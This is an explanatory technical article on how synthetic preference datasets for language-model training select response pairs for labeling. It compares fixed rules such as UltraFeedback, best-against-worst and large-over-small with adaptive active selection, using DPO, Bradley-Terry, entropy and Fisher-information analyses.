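# Static response-pair selection and wasted annotation budget in synthetic preference datasets

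## How a synthetic preference dataset is made

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses, one marked as better. Developers use these datasets late in a language model's training, when it can already predict text and follow instructions, to train it to give answers that people find more helpful, more accurate or safer. The dataset is synthetic when language models both write the responses and mark the better ones. The person or model that marks the better response is called the judge.

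Because judging costs money, few projects pay for a verdict on every possible pair of responses. Most pipelines use a single rule to decide which responses the judge sees and which two go into the dataset. Developers choose this rule before collecting any labels and apply it to every prompt. Researchers have studied how much judging such rules waste, and whether a rule that learns from the labels as they come in wastes less, with mixed results.

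### One prompt through the pipeline

For a prompt such as "Why does bread dough rise?", the pipeline first collects several answers, which form the prompt's candidate pool. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that later pipelines have widely imitated, drew four models at random for each prompt from a set of 17 that ranged from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 downloadable models answer every prompt, ranging in size from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. These pools deliberately mix stronger and weaker models because the judge cannot rank answers that are equally good. A pool can also come from sampling one model more than once. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) took two answers per prompt from a single model with 8 billion parameters. Candidates are on-policy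 if the current version of the model being trained writes them.

The next step is to judge the responses, and one way is to give each a score. Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 written criteria for scores from 1 to 5 on four aspects (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness) and had it score all four responses to a prompt together, to keep the scores consistent. Melikidze and colleagues kept the four aspects but used a newer judge, Qwen3-235B, and scored each response separately. They also averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, instead of using the single digit it would have written. In their tests, whole-number scores left 14.7% of pairs tied, with no better response to label, while the weighted average left no ties.

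The other way is to show the judge two responses together and ask which is better. A single verdict can depend on which response comes first, so Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 verdicts per pair, shuffling the order of the responses, and used the majority verdict. On average, about 92% of verdicts matched the majority for helpfulness pairs and 88% for pairs of summaries.

The pipeline then selects pairs from the scored responses. Four responses make six possible pairs, and most pipelines keep one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, describes the usual UltraFeedback recipe, which pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly drawn lower-rated one. Suppose the four bread answers average 4.6, 4.4, 3.1 and 1.8 (invented numbers). The recipe might pair 4.6 with 1.8, or 4.6 with 4.4. The difference between the two scores is the pair's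 quality gap, which is 2.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Either way, the stored preference pair contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not how much better the chosen response was. The same information is lost from human judgments. Some early projects had labelers grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and, as Lambert notes, still reduced the answer to a binary signal before training.

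### What training does with a pair

The pairs have two main uses. One is to fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. To get from numbers to verdicts, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. The trained reward model can then be used to train a language model through reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of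 several responses.

The second use skips the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains the language model on the pairs directly. It needs two copies of the model: π, which training changes, and πref, which stays frozen as a reference. Write x for the prompt, w for the chosen response and l for the rejected one, so that π(w|x) is the probability that the model produces w when given x. The loss is

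L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(w|x) / πref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x) / πref(l|x)) ) ]

Each ratio measures how much more likely a response is under the model being trained than under the frozen reference copy. The loss falls as the chosen response's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. E is the average over the dataset, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with β log(π/πref) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this term an implicit reward.

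"Direct Preference Optimization" also derives how strongly each pair changes the model, which matters for wasted annotation. The weight on each pair is σ(r̂l − r̂w), where r̂l and r̂w are the implicit rewards of the rejected and chosen responses. If training starts from the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero at the first step, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weights then diverge. A pair that the model orders correctly by a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while one it orders wrongly by the same margin has a weight of about 0.95. (An ordinary reward model's loss behaves the same way.) The weight multiplies the difference between two gradients, one that makes the chosen response more likely and one that makes the rejected response more likely. When the two responses are nearly identical, these gradients mostly cancel, however large the weight.

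### Why labels still cost something

People labeled preference data before models did. Cui and colleagues turned to GPT-4 in 2023 because limits of time, money and knowledge had kept human preference datasets small or confined to a few tasks. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The switch also required a model that could judge responses well enough. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook, dates that ability to the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He estimates that a preference now costs $1 to more than $10 from a person and less than a cent from a model. Banerjee and colleagues give similar figures of $1.30 per human pair and one to two cents per synthetic pair, including the cost of writing the synthetic responses.

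Judging 60,000 pairs at one or two cents each costs roughly $600 to $1,200, so there is arguably little reason to economise for everyday English chat. The case for economising is stronger when a cheap judge is unreliable or when the judge is expensive.

For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal documents written by a language model, producing 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons. The researchers value this time at about $48,500, or about $16 a judgment, although some of the lawyers worked for free.

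Model judges can also be unreliable in languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found inconsistent results and a tendency to trust model judges too much, often without adequate checks by people who know the language. *IndoPref* (2025) reports that Indonesian had no dataset of native human preferences, so fluent speakers had to write the material and human annotators had to compare it.

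The cost of a large judge model alone can cancel the savings. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labeling costs about $0.36 per example with GPT-5.2 Pro, which is close to what the same researchers paid crowdworkers, and at most $0.0025 with a model run on one's own hardware. The estimate assumes about 10,000 tokens per example, and the labels were for sentiment rather than preference.

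### Two units for one budget

The annotation budget is the number of judgments a project can pay for. Researchers count judgments as either scored responses or pairwise comparisons, so the same dataset can seem to need few judgments by one count and many by the other.

Suppose one project has 1,000 prompts with 30 candidate responses each, scores every candidate, and keeps one pair per prompt. It scores 30,000 responses to produce 1,000 pairs. A second project picks two candidates per prompt before any scoring and scores only those, so it produces 1,000 pairs from 2,000 scored responses. The first project does fifteen times as much scoring, but a count of finished pairs would not show the difference.

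The reported size of UltraFeedback depends on what is counted and which version is used. GPT-4 scored 255,864 responses. Cui and colleagues list 340,025 pairs, because four scored responses to a prompt can form up to six pairs. The cleaned version that Melikidze and colleagues use has 60,829 prompts, with one pair for each.

There is no standard way to convert between the units either. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one document against a list of criteria and 1.92 minutes to compare two documents. Scoring both documents in a pair would therefore take a lawyer about five times as long as comparing them directly. When a model is the judge, the conversion depends on the software. Melikidze and colleagues describe their method as needing one comparison per prompt, but their judge makes that comparison by scoring two responses on four aspects,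 which takes eight calls. Banerjee and colleagues make 32 calls for one comparison.

### Fixed and adaptive selection

Static selection means picking response pairs by a fixed rule, which the developers set in advance and apply to every prompt without using the labels already collected. The rule may still use the judge's scores for the current prompt, as the UltraFeedback recipe does.

Adaptive selection picks each pair with a model that keeps learning from the labels collected so far. The pipeline of Melikidze and colleagues processes prompts in batches of 64. A helper reward model predicts a reward for every candidate response and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A formula called the acquisition rule uses these values to select two responses per prompt. The judge labels only those two, the pair joins the dataset, and the helper retrains on the enlarged dataset before the next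 batch. The helper serves only to select pairs, so once the dataset is complete, developers train a separate reward model or language model on it as usual.

The two approaches differ in one step, how they select the pair. Some fixed rules need scores before they select a pair, while an adaptive rule selects the pair first. The prompts, candidate pool, judge, stored record and final training can all stay the same, so researchers can isolate the effect of the selection rule by changing only that rule.

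Even a comparison that changes only the selection rule can mislead, because a fixed rule and an adaptive rule may also differ in the kind of pair they select. If an adaptive rule that selects pairs with a wide quality gap beats a fixed rule that selects pairs at random, the improvement may come from the wide gaps rather than from adapting.

### Two kinds of waste

According to the *ActiveUltraFeedback* project page, fixed rules "can waste annotation budget on uninformative response pairs". "Uninformative" covers two different failures.

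A project can pay for a label whose outcome was predictable. If the largest model in the pool writes a careful explanation of yeast and carbon dioxide and the smallest writes a garbled one, the careful explanation will almost certainly win. When a helper model already gives the better answer a 99% chance of winning, a label confirming that result will teach it almost nothing.

A project can also keep a pair that contributes little to training. The model may already order the two responses correctly by a wide margin, so the pair's weight is close to zero. Or the responses may be so alike that raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other nearly cancel out.

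Either failure can occur without the other. The bread pair with scores of 4.6 and 1.8 has an obvious winner, so paying a judge to label it is poor value. Yet on the first step of DPO it has the same weight of 0.5 as every other pair, and the model may learn a lot from it. When the scores are 4.6 and 4.4, the winner is hard to predict, but the model may learn very little from the pair. A rule that labels only close calls can therefore avoid paying for predictable labels and still choose pairs that are of little use in training.

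## The fixed rules for choosing pairs, and what each costs

Most published pipelines pick pairs by one of four fixed rules or a mixture of them. The rules differ in how many responses the judge has to score before the pipeline can pick a pair, from none to the whole candidate pool.

### The four rules

The simplest rule draws two responses from the pool at random and has the judge mark the better one. This requires scoring two responses per prompt or making one comparison. Banerjee and colleagues' dataset follows this rule by default because its pool contains only two responses per prompt.

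The UltraFeedback rule pairs the best of four random responses with a random one of the other three, so it takes four scores per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues say the openly released models Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 came from pipelines of this general kind. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tülu 3's developers at the Allen Institute for AI started with 271,000 prompts, had GPT-4o score responses from strong models, and paired the top-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. The scoring cost about $10,000, or just under four cents a prompt.

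The best-against-worst rule scores every response in the pool and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, so a pool of m responses requires m scores. In a common version, the model being trained writes five answers and a reward model scores them. With the 30-model pool of Melikidze and colleagues, the rule requires 30 scores per pair.

The fourth rule uses no scores. A large model and a small model from the same family each answer the prompt, and the pipeline marks the large model's answer as chosen without checking either answer. Melikidze and colleagues use Qwen3 32B (32 billion parameters) and Qwen3 0.6B (0.6 billion).

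Recent open models tend to combine the rules. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or reason at length first. It reuses Tülu 3's judged pairs for direct answers. For reasoning, it generates new pairs with Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B and labels the larger model's answer as chosen.

The Allen Institute made similar changes to its own recipe. According to RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, a set of lecture slides, the Olmo 3 team ended up requiring weak models in the judged pool, taking the worst response as the rejected one, and adding unjudged pairs that prefer a large model's response to a small model's. The model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), calls these "delta-maximizing" changes critical to the quality of the data. Scored pairs are still used, though. For the writing prompts in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026),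 the developers sampled responses and built pairs from their own reward model's scores. They wrote and annotated their instruction-following pairs by hand.

### What the scores buy

We can calculate what the labels yield under each rule by assuming that the quality of the responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution and that the judge measures it without error. Quality is expressed in standard deviations from the average response.

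Two random responses differ by 2/√π, or 1.13, on average. Four random responses, sorted from best to worst, average 1.03, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.03. The UltraFeedback rule keeps the best and draws one of the other three at random. Those three average −0.34, so the expected gap is 1.37. The last column of the table multiplies the number of scores per prompt by the 60,829 prompts in the cleaned UltraFeedback set.

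| Rule | Scores per prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Expected gap | Scores for 60,829 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 | 121,658 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | 1.03 | −0.34 | 1.37 | 243,316 |
| Best against worst of four | 4 | 1.03 | −1.03 | 2.06 | 243,316 |
| Best against worst of thirty | 30 | 2.04 | −2.04 | 4.09 | 1,824,870 |

The UltraFeedback rule needs four scores per pair, twice as many as a random pair, but widens the expected gap by only about a fifth. A third of the time it matches the best response with the runner-up, and those pairs have an expected gap of 0.73, narrower than a random pair's. The judge has already scored all four responses, so always pairing the best with the worst would widen the rule's expected gap by half with no extra labels. The two extra scores do improve the chosen response, which averages 1.03 instead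 of 0.56.

Going from four responses to thirty requires 7.5 times as many scores and doubles the gap between the highest and lowest. Returns then shrink quickly, and the gap reaches only 5.49 at 200 responses.

Real judges make errors. If those errors have the same spread as quality itself, every true gap shrinks to about 71% of the figure in the table, so the ranking of the rules stays the same. Quality in real pools also doesn't follow a normal curve exactly, and if a pool includes a few very weak models, its worst responses will be worse than the table suggests. The table has no row for the large-over-small rule because that rule's gap depends entirely on which two models the developers pick.

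### When a larger pool stops helping

Scoring more responses per prompt widens the gap between the best and the worst, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this eventually stops helping. They had four models, two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, write between 5 and 200 answers to every prompt. A reward model scored the answers, and they used DPO to train each model to prefer its best answer over its worst. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with a reference model's answers. The win rates below are corrected for length, since judges tend to favor longer answers.

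None of the four models improved steadily as the number of answers grew. The instruction-tuned Llama won 45.2% of comparisons after training on the best and worst of 5 answers, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Going from 20 to 400 required scoring 380 more answers per prompt, and the win rate fell by 4.9 points.

To find out which end of the pair was at fault, Xiao and colleagues marked seven positions among 200 scored answers: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven positions make 21 pairings, and they trained all four models on each, 84 in total. The best results came from a chosen response at or near the top and a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean. Repeating part of the test with 400 answers, they got these results for the instruction-tuned Llama when the chosen response was the best of all:

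| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| The mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

The exact figure of two standard deviations matters less than it first appears. Anything from there up to a perfectly average answer works about equally well. Performance drops when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one, and it drops again at the very bottom. (Even the worst pairing beat the 23.8% that the model scored before this training.)

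Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of pairing the best response with the worst to overfitting. These pairs reached the lowest training loss of the six sets they tracked but still produced a weaker model, as one would expect if the responses are easy to tell apart for reasons that don't carry over to new prompts. Their mathematical argument is less convincing. They estimate that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows like 2σ√(2 log n) for n samples, and reason that the loss saturates as the gap widens. But the DPO loss depends on the implicit rewards, not on the judge's scores.

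Their remedy is another fixed rule, which takes the best of all n answers as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the position two standard deviations below the mean. On a normal curve it would average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but that is still well inside the range that works. With this rule, more samples helped all four models, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama between 100 and 200 samples.

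The improvement is small for the amount of scoring it requires. At 400 answers per prompt, the new rule took the instruction-tuned Llama to 49.1%. The same researchers got 45.2% from five answers, and an earlier team had reported 48.2% from five. Scoring eighty times as many answers therefore added about one to four points, which is practical only when the judge is a reward model that takes little compute to run. The result also concerns repeated samples from one model. With answers from a pool of 30 different models, Melikidze and colleagues found that pairing the best answer with the worst trained a much better chat model than random pairing did.

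### Large over small, without a judge

The case for skipping the judge rests on the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, who call the quality gap "delta". If a model can already write answers at least as good as the chosen response, training it to imitate that response should do nothing or make it worse. The hypothesis is that preference training on the pair can still improve the model beyond the quality of the chosen response, because the pair shows a direction of improvement.

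Their clearest demonstration uses a deliberately arbitrary measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes 5.9 of them on average. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, lowered that to 4.4 when every response had three headings. DPO on pairs whose chosen response had three headings and whose rejected response had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using three headings in both responses left it at 6.1. No training response had more than three headings, so the model must have learned the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

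The effect is much smaller for ordinary quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

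They then rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data without its judge or its strong models. They kept the prompts and the starting model, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The starting model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training on the original Tülu 3 data raised that average to 63.0, and training on the Qwen pairs raised it to 63.4. The model trained on the Qwen pairs scored 5.9 points higher than Qwen 2.5 3B, which generated the chosen responses and averages 57.5.

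The labels in such a dataset are sometimes wrong, since the small model occasionally writes the better answer. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of these pairs. When Geng and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's labels and trained on those instead, the average was 62.9, so correcting about a fifth of the labels brought no overall gain.

Geng and colleagues built all 21 possible large-over-small datasets from seven Qwen 2.5 models and measured the quality gap in each with GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale. Wider gaps gave better students until the gap reached about 0.55, where the benefit leveled off. The two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32B and the 14B made the student worse. Both responses in those pairs were far better than the student's own, and training lowered the probability of both. They suspect the student was learning to avoid good answers.

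They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a logistic regression classifier. Let θ* be the direction of the perfect classifier. Let αc, αr and α0 be the cosines of the angles that the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student make with it. Training moves the student toward the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one, which is movement along the difference between the two teachers' directions. The part of that difference that points along θ* has length αc − αr. This is positive whenever the stronger teacher really is stronger, however bad both may be. The student can improve if

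(αc − αr)(1 − α0²) > α0 · s

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's existing errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so s is usually close to zero. Training also has to stop before the student absorbs the teachers' own mistakes.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, object that two fixed models don't differ only in scattered errors. They also have habits, and the same two sets of habits turn up in every pair. Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30% (invented numbers). If pc and pr are those two rates, a classifier that sees only the bullet points will pick the chosen response with accuracy

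½ + ½ |pc − pr|

which is 75% here. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the same two models answer them. The student can lower its loss by learning to write bullet points, whether or not its answers get any better.

One test replaced the responses in a judged dataset, which many models had helped write, with responses from a single pair of models. The original data raised OLMo2-1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Among students from other model families, pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made about half worse, and the rest either stayed flat or scored well below what they reached with the original data. Having more models write the responses, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most students.

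This is hard to reconcile with the result from Geng and colleagues, whose method scored 55.0 on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, against 54.8 for the judged Olmo 2 preference data. The two teams used different students, generating models and benchmarks, so either result could be the exception. The developers of Olmo 3 had already encountered one of the habits in question, larger models' tendency to write longer answers. In the chat portions of their data, they therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This filter doesn't address differences in formatting or phrasing.

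### The gap or the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a different view of what makes a pair useful. They started from the same model as Geng and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B before preference training. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they used a reward model to sort five responses into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers.

With the best response always chosen, lowering the rejected response from high to worst raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. With the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen response from low to best increased it from 25.8% to 36.5%. The second comparison also widens the gap between the two responses, so it can't show on its own whether the gain came from the better chosen response or the wider gap. Pan and colleagues therefore built datasets with identical chosen responses and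 changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 on the reward model's scale added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another dataset added 0.8. Improving the chosen responses at a roughly constant gap added between 7.1 and 8.7.

If this is right, the UltraFeedback rule wastes less than the table of gaps implies. Choosing the rejected response at random makes the score gap much smaller, but the chosen response is still the highest-scoring of the four. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with the worst and pairing it with a random one performed about equally well on several tasks.

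Their theoretical argument starts from the distribution that would minimise the DPO loss exactly. If πw and πl are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and the two are drawn independently, the trained model should satisfy

π(y|x) ∝ (πw(y|x) / πl(y|x))^(1/β) · πref(y|x)

When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to πw, so the model copies the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer from this that it is unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the responses it learns to prefer.

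Geng and colleagues' results contradict that. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and the student that learned to prefer its answers scored 36.1. The formula allows for this at the values of β that developers use. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as likely to be chosen as rejected gains a factor of 1,024 over the reference model. An exponent that large would push a model far beyond its examples, much as it did with the bold headings.

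Both teams gained less from chosen responses that were much weaker than the student, and both found that widening an already wide gap does little. When the chosen responses were better than the student's own, Geng and colleagues saw almost no further benefit, while Pan and colleagues saw a large one. The choice of benchmark probably explains some of this difference. Most of the change that Pan and colleagues report is on AlpacaEval 2. Their score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose only from 79.3 to 80.4 when the quality of the chosen response went from low to best. Geng and colleagues average over eleven benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.

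*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to neglect the rejected response. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's, and the easiest way to increase that ratio is to push the rejected response's probability toward zero. In the paper's example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 would multiply the ratio by 2.5, while cutting the rejected response's to 0.01 would multiply it by 10, and further cuts could increase it without limit. Training can therefore reduce the loss without making the chosen response more likely.

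That doesn't contradict the experiments of Pan and colleagues, because a rejected response can strongly affect training even if its score is a poor predictor of the direction of that effect.

### Where rejected responses should come from

Pan and colleagues sorted rejected responses by score, while *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted them by which model wrote them. The paper studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. The usual practice is to take the teacher's answer as chosen and the student's as rejected, on the theory that a model learns most from its own mistakes.

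The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, then trained with DPO on 24,248 further problems. The chosen program passed all its tests and the rejected program failed at least one test, so running the code replaced a judge. Among students of the same size, only the source of the rejected programs varied.

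Rejected programs from smaller models worked better in all 18 combinations of student and smaller Qwen model. The 14B student solved 59.6% of new problems when the rejected programs came from the original 14B model, 58.2% when they came from the student itself after its imitation training, and 62.6% when they came from a 3B model. Continuing to imitate the chosen programs, with no rejected ones, gave 60.9%, so training on the student's own mistakes was worse than using no rejected programs. The same was true at 7B and 32B. At 72B, rejected programs from the original model helped a little, and those from smaller models helped more.

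The math results show the same trend but are less consistent. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 14B student scored 83.2% when the rejected answers came from the 3B model and 81.3% when they came from the original 14B model. On AIME, a harder and much smaller set, rejected answers from some of the smaller models led to lower scores than the student's own answers did.

Cai and colleagues then tested what made the rejected programs useful. For the 14B student, replacing each one with gibberish of the same length gave 60.9%, the same as using no rejected programs. Replacing them with failed programs written for other problems gave 62.0%, and shuffling the tokens of those programs so that they no longer ran or made sense gave 61.7%. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the specific mistake in each answer.

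The other useful property was low probability under the student model. The researchers had each source write eight candidates per problem and selected among them by the probability the 14B student assigned them before DPO. They kept only problems where the competing candidates failed the same fraction of tests and had nearly the same length. For the 1.5B source, picking unlikely candidates gave 63.1% and picking likely ones gave 61.9%. Unlikely candidates did better for every source.

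In each of these datasets, the chosen programs all come from one source and the rejected ones from another. Curci and colleagues warn about this arrangement, but it worked here, possibly because the tests guaranteed that every label was correct. It isn't clear that the finding extends to open-ended chat, where nothing guarantees correct labels. The last experiment poses a problem for fixed rules that select by score. Its competing candidates had all failed the same share of tests, so a judge that scored them by that share would have rated them equal, yet training on them produced measurably different students.

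## How much a label can teach

When one response is much better than the other, the judge's verdict is easy to predict, so we learn little by paying for it. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response's chance of winning, which we can use to calculate how uncertain the verdict is and how much it would help us estimate the difference in reward.

### What one verdict reveals

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin that lands heads carries exactly one. Suppose response A's reward is 3 higher than response B's, which gives A a 95.3% chance of winning. A verdict for A then carries 0.07 bits, and a verdict for B carries 4.4. The upset would be worth paying for, but it happens only about once in 21 comparisons. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the entropy of the verdict:

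H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For this pair, the entropy is 0.28 bits. On average, the label can't reveal more than that about anything, however cleverly we use it.

Fisher information measures how well the verdict pins down the size of the reward gap. Write d for the gap, so that A wins with probability p = σ(d). If A wins, the log-probability of what we saw is log σ(d), and its slope as d changes is 1 − p. If B wins, the slope is −p. A steep slope means that the verdict strongly favors some values of d over others. Fisher information is the average squared slope:

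p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

With n independent verdicts on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). The last column of the table gives the number of verdicts needed, by this formula, to reduce the standard error to 0.5.

| Reward gap | Chance that A wins | Entropy (bits) | Fisher information | Verdicts for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
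| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.84 | 0.197 | 20 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.28 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 0.0066 | 602 |

Both measures are highest for a tie, but Fisher information falls faster as the gap widens. At a gap of 5, about 598 of the 602 verdicts go to A, and almost everything we learn about the size of the gap depends on how many upsets there are. (The column assumes that the judge's verdicts vary from one try to the next. A model judge run without randomness would just repeat its first answer.)

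The same quantity appears in proofs about how many comparisons a learner needs. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns a reward function from comparisons between records of its own behavior. Their bound on the agent's average shortfall after T comparisons is proportional to √(κ/T), leaving out other factors, where κ is the largest value of 1/[p(1 − p)] among the comparisons the problem allows. If gaps can reach 3, κ is 22, and if they can reach 5, it is 150, so the wider range requires about seven times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. This is a worst case, and a learner that mostly selects close pairs can do better.

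### Close calls between responses that barely differ

Labels are collected to train a reward model that also predicts verdicts on new pairs, so it matters what distinguishes the two responses in a labeled pair. The table covers only how much a label teaches about the gap in its own pair. Ties seem to be the best choice by that measure, but that is not enough reason to spend the whole budget on them.

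Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, work this out for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. In practice, the features are the outputs of the reward network's last hidden layer. If φA and φB are the feature lists of the two responses, one comparison adds

(φA − φB)(φA − φB)ᵀ · p(1 − p)

to the Fisher information about the weights. Two identical responses have the most uncertain verdict possible, and p(1 − p) is at its maximum. But φA − φB is zero, so the label reveals nothing about the weights.

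*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google DeepMind. A prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, and a language model wrote sixteen answers. An ensemble of 100 small reward networks then estimated how informative each pair of answers would be. The pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." ranked last, and the pair "positive" and "Neutral." ranked first. A judge might find it hard to choose between the answers in the last pair, but the choice would provide almost no information about what makes a good answer.

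Suppose two responses differ in a single feature, by an amount x, and the feature has weight w. The reward gap is then wx, and a label's information about w is x²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. In units of 1/w², this information is 0 at a gap of 0, 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.41 at 3 and 0.17 at 5. It peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A pair with a fairly predictable winner can therefore be more informative than a close call, as long as the responses differ that much in the feature we want to learn about.

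Shen and colleagues recommend comparing responses with moderate reward differences, noting that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. They tested eight ways of choosing pairs, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They used existing reward models in place of human judges. Two rules based on Fisher information produced the reward models that ranked new responses best, and their results varied less across five repeats. Rules that picked the pairs closest to 50-50 or those with the widest predicted gaps did worse.

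The best choice also depends on what the reward model is for. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) want to predict the winner of every pair, not the size of the gap. Suppose we are confident that one pair's gap lies between 0.5 and 4.5, and another's between −0.3 and 0.5 (invented numbers). A rule that targets the largest uncertainty would buy a label for the first pair, since its range is five times as wide. But the winner of that pair is already clear, because the whole range is above zero. Zhao and Jun would buy the label for the second pair, whose winner is still uncertain.

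This approach can require many verdicts when two responses are almost equally good. At a true gap of 0.1, it takes about 1,600 verdicts to put the estimate two standard errors from zero, and predicting the wrong winner of such a pair does little harm. Verdicts on related pairs can reduce that total, but no number of verdicts would resolve an exact tie. Zhao and Jun's analysis assumes there are no exact ties.

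### Doubt that labels can remove

A reward model may give response A a 50% chance of beating response B for two different reasons. Its training data may have included nothing like these responses, in which case a label would help. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data. Or the responses may be equally good, in which case judges will keep splitting evenly however many labels we collect. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the judgment.

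A single prediction can't separate them, but we can use an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting settings. The models' predictions should agree where the labels determine the answer, and can differ where they don't. The table shows the same ensemble's predictions for three pairs.

| Predicted chance that A wins | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the members' predictions | Information from a label |
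|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from every member | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 from half, 0.1 from the other half | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99 from every member | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The last column is the mutual information between the label and the choice of ensemble member. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned it into a practical way of choosing what to label, and showed how to apply it to preferences between pairs. If member k predicts that A wins with probability pₖ, the formula is

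I = H(average of pₖ) − average of H(pₖ)

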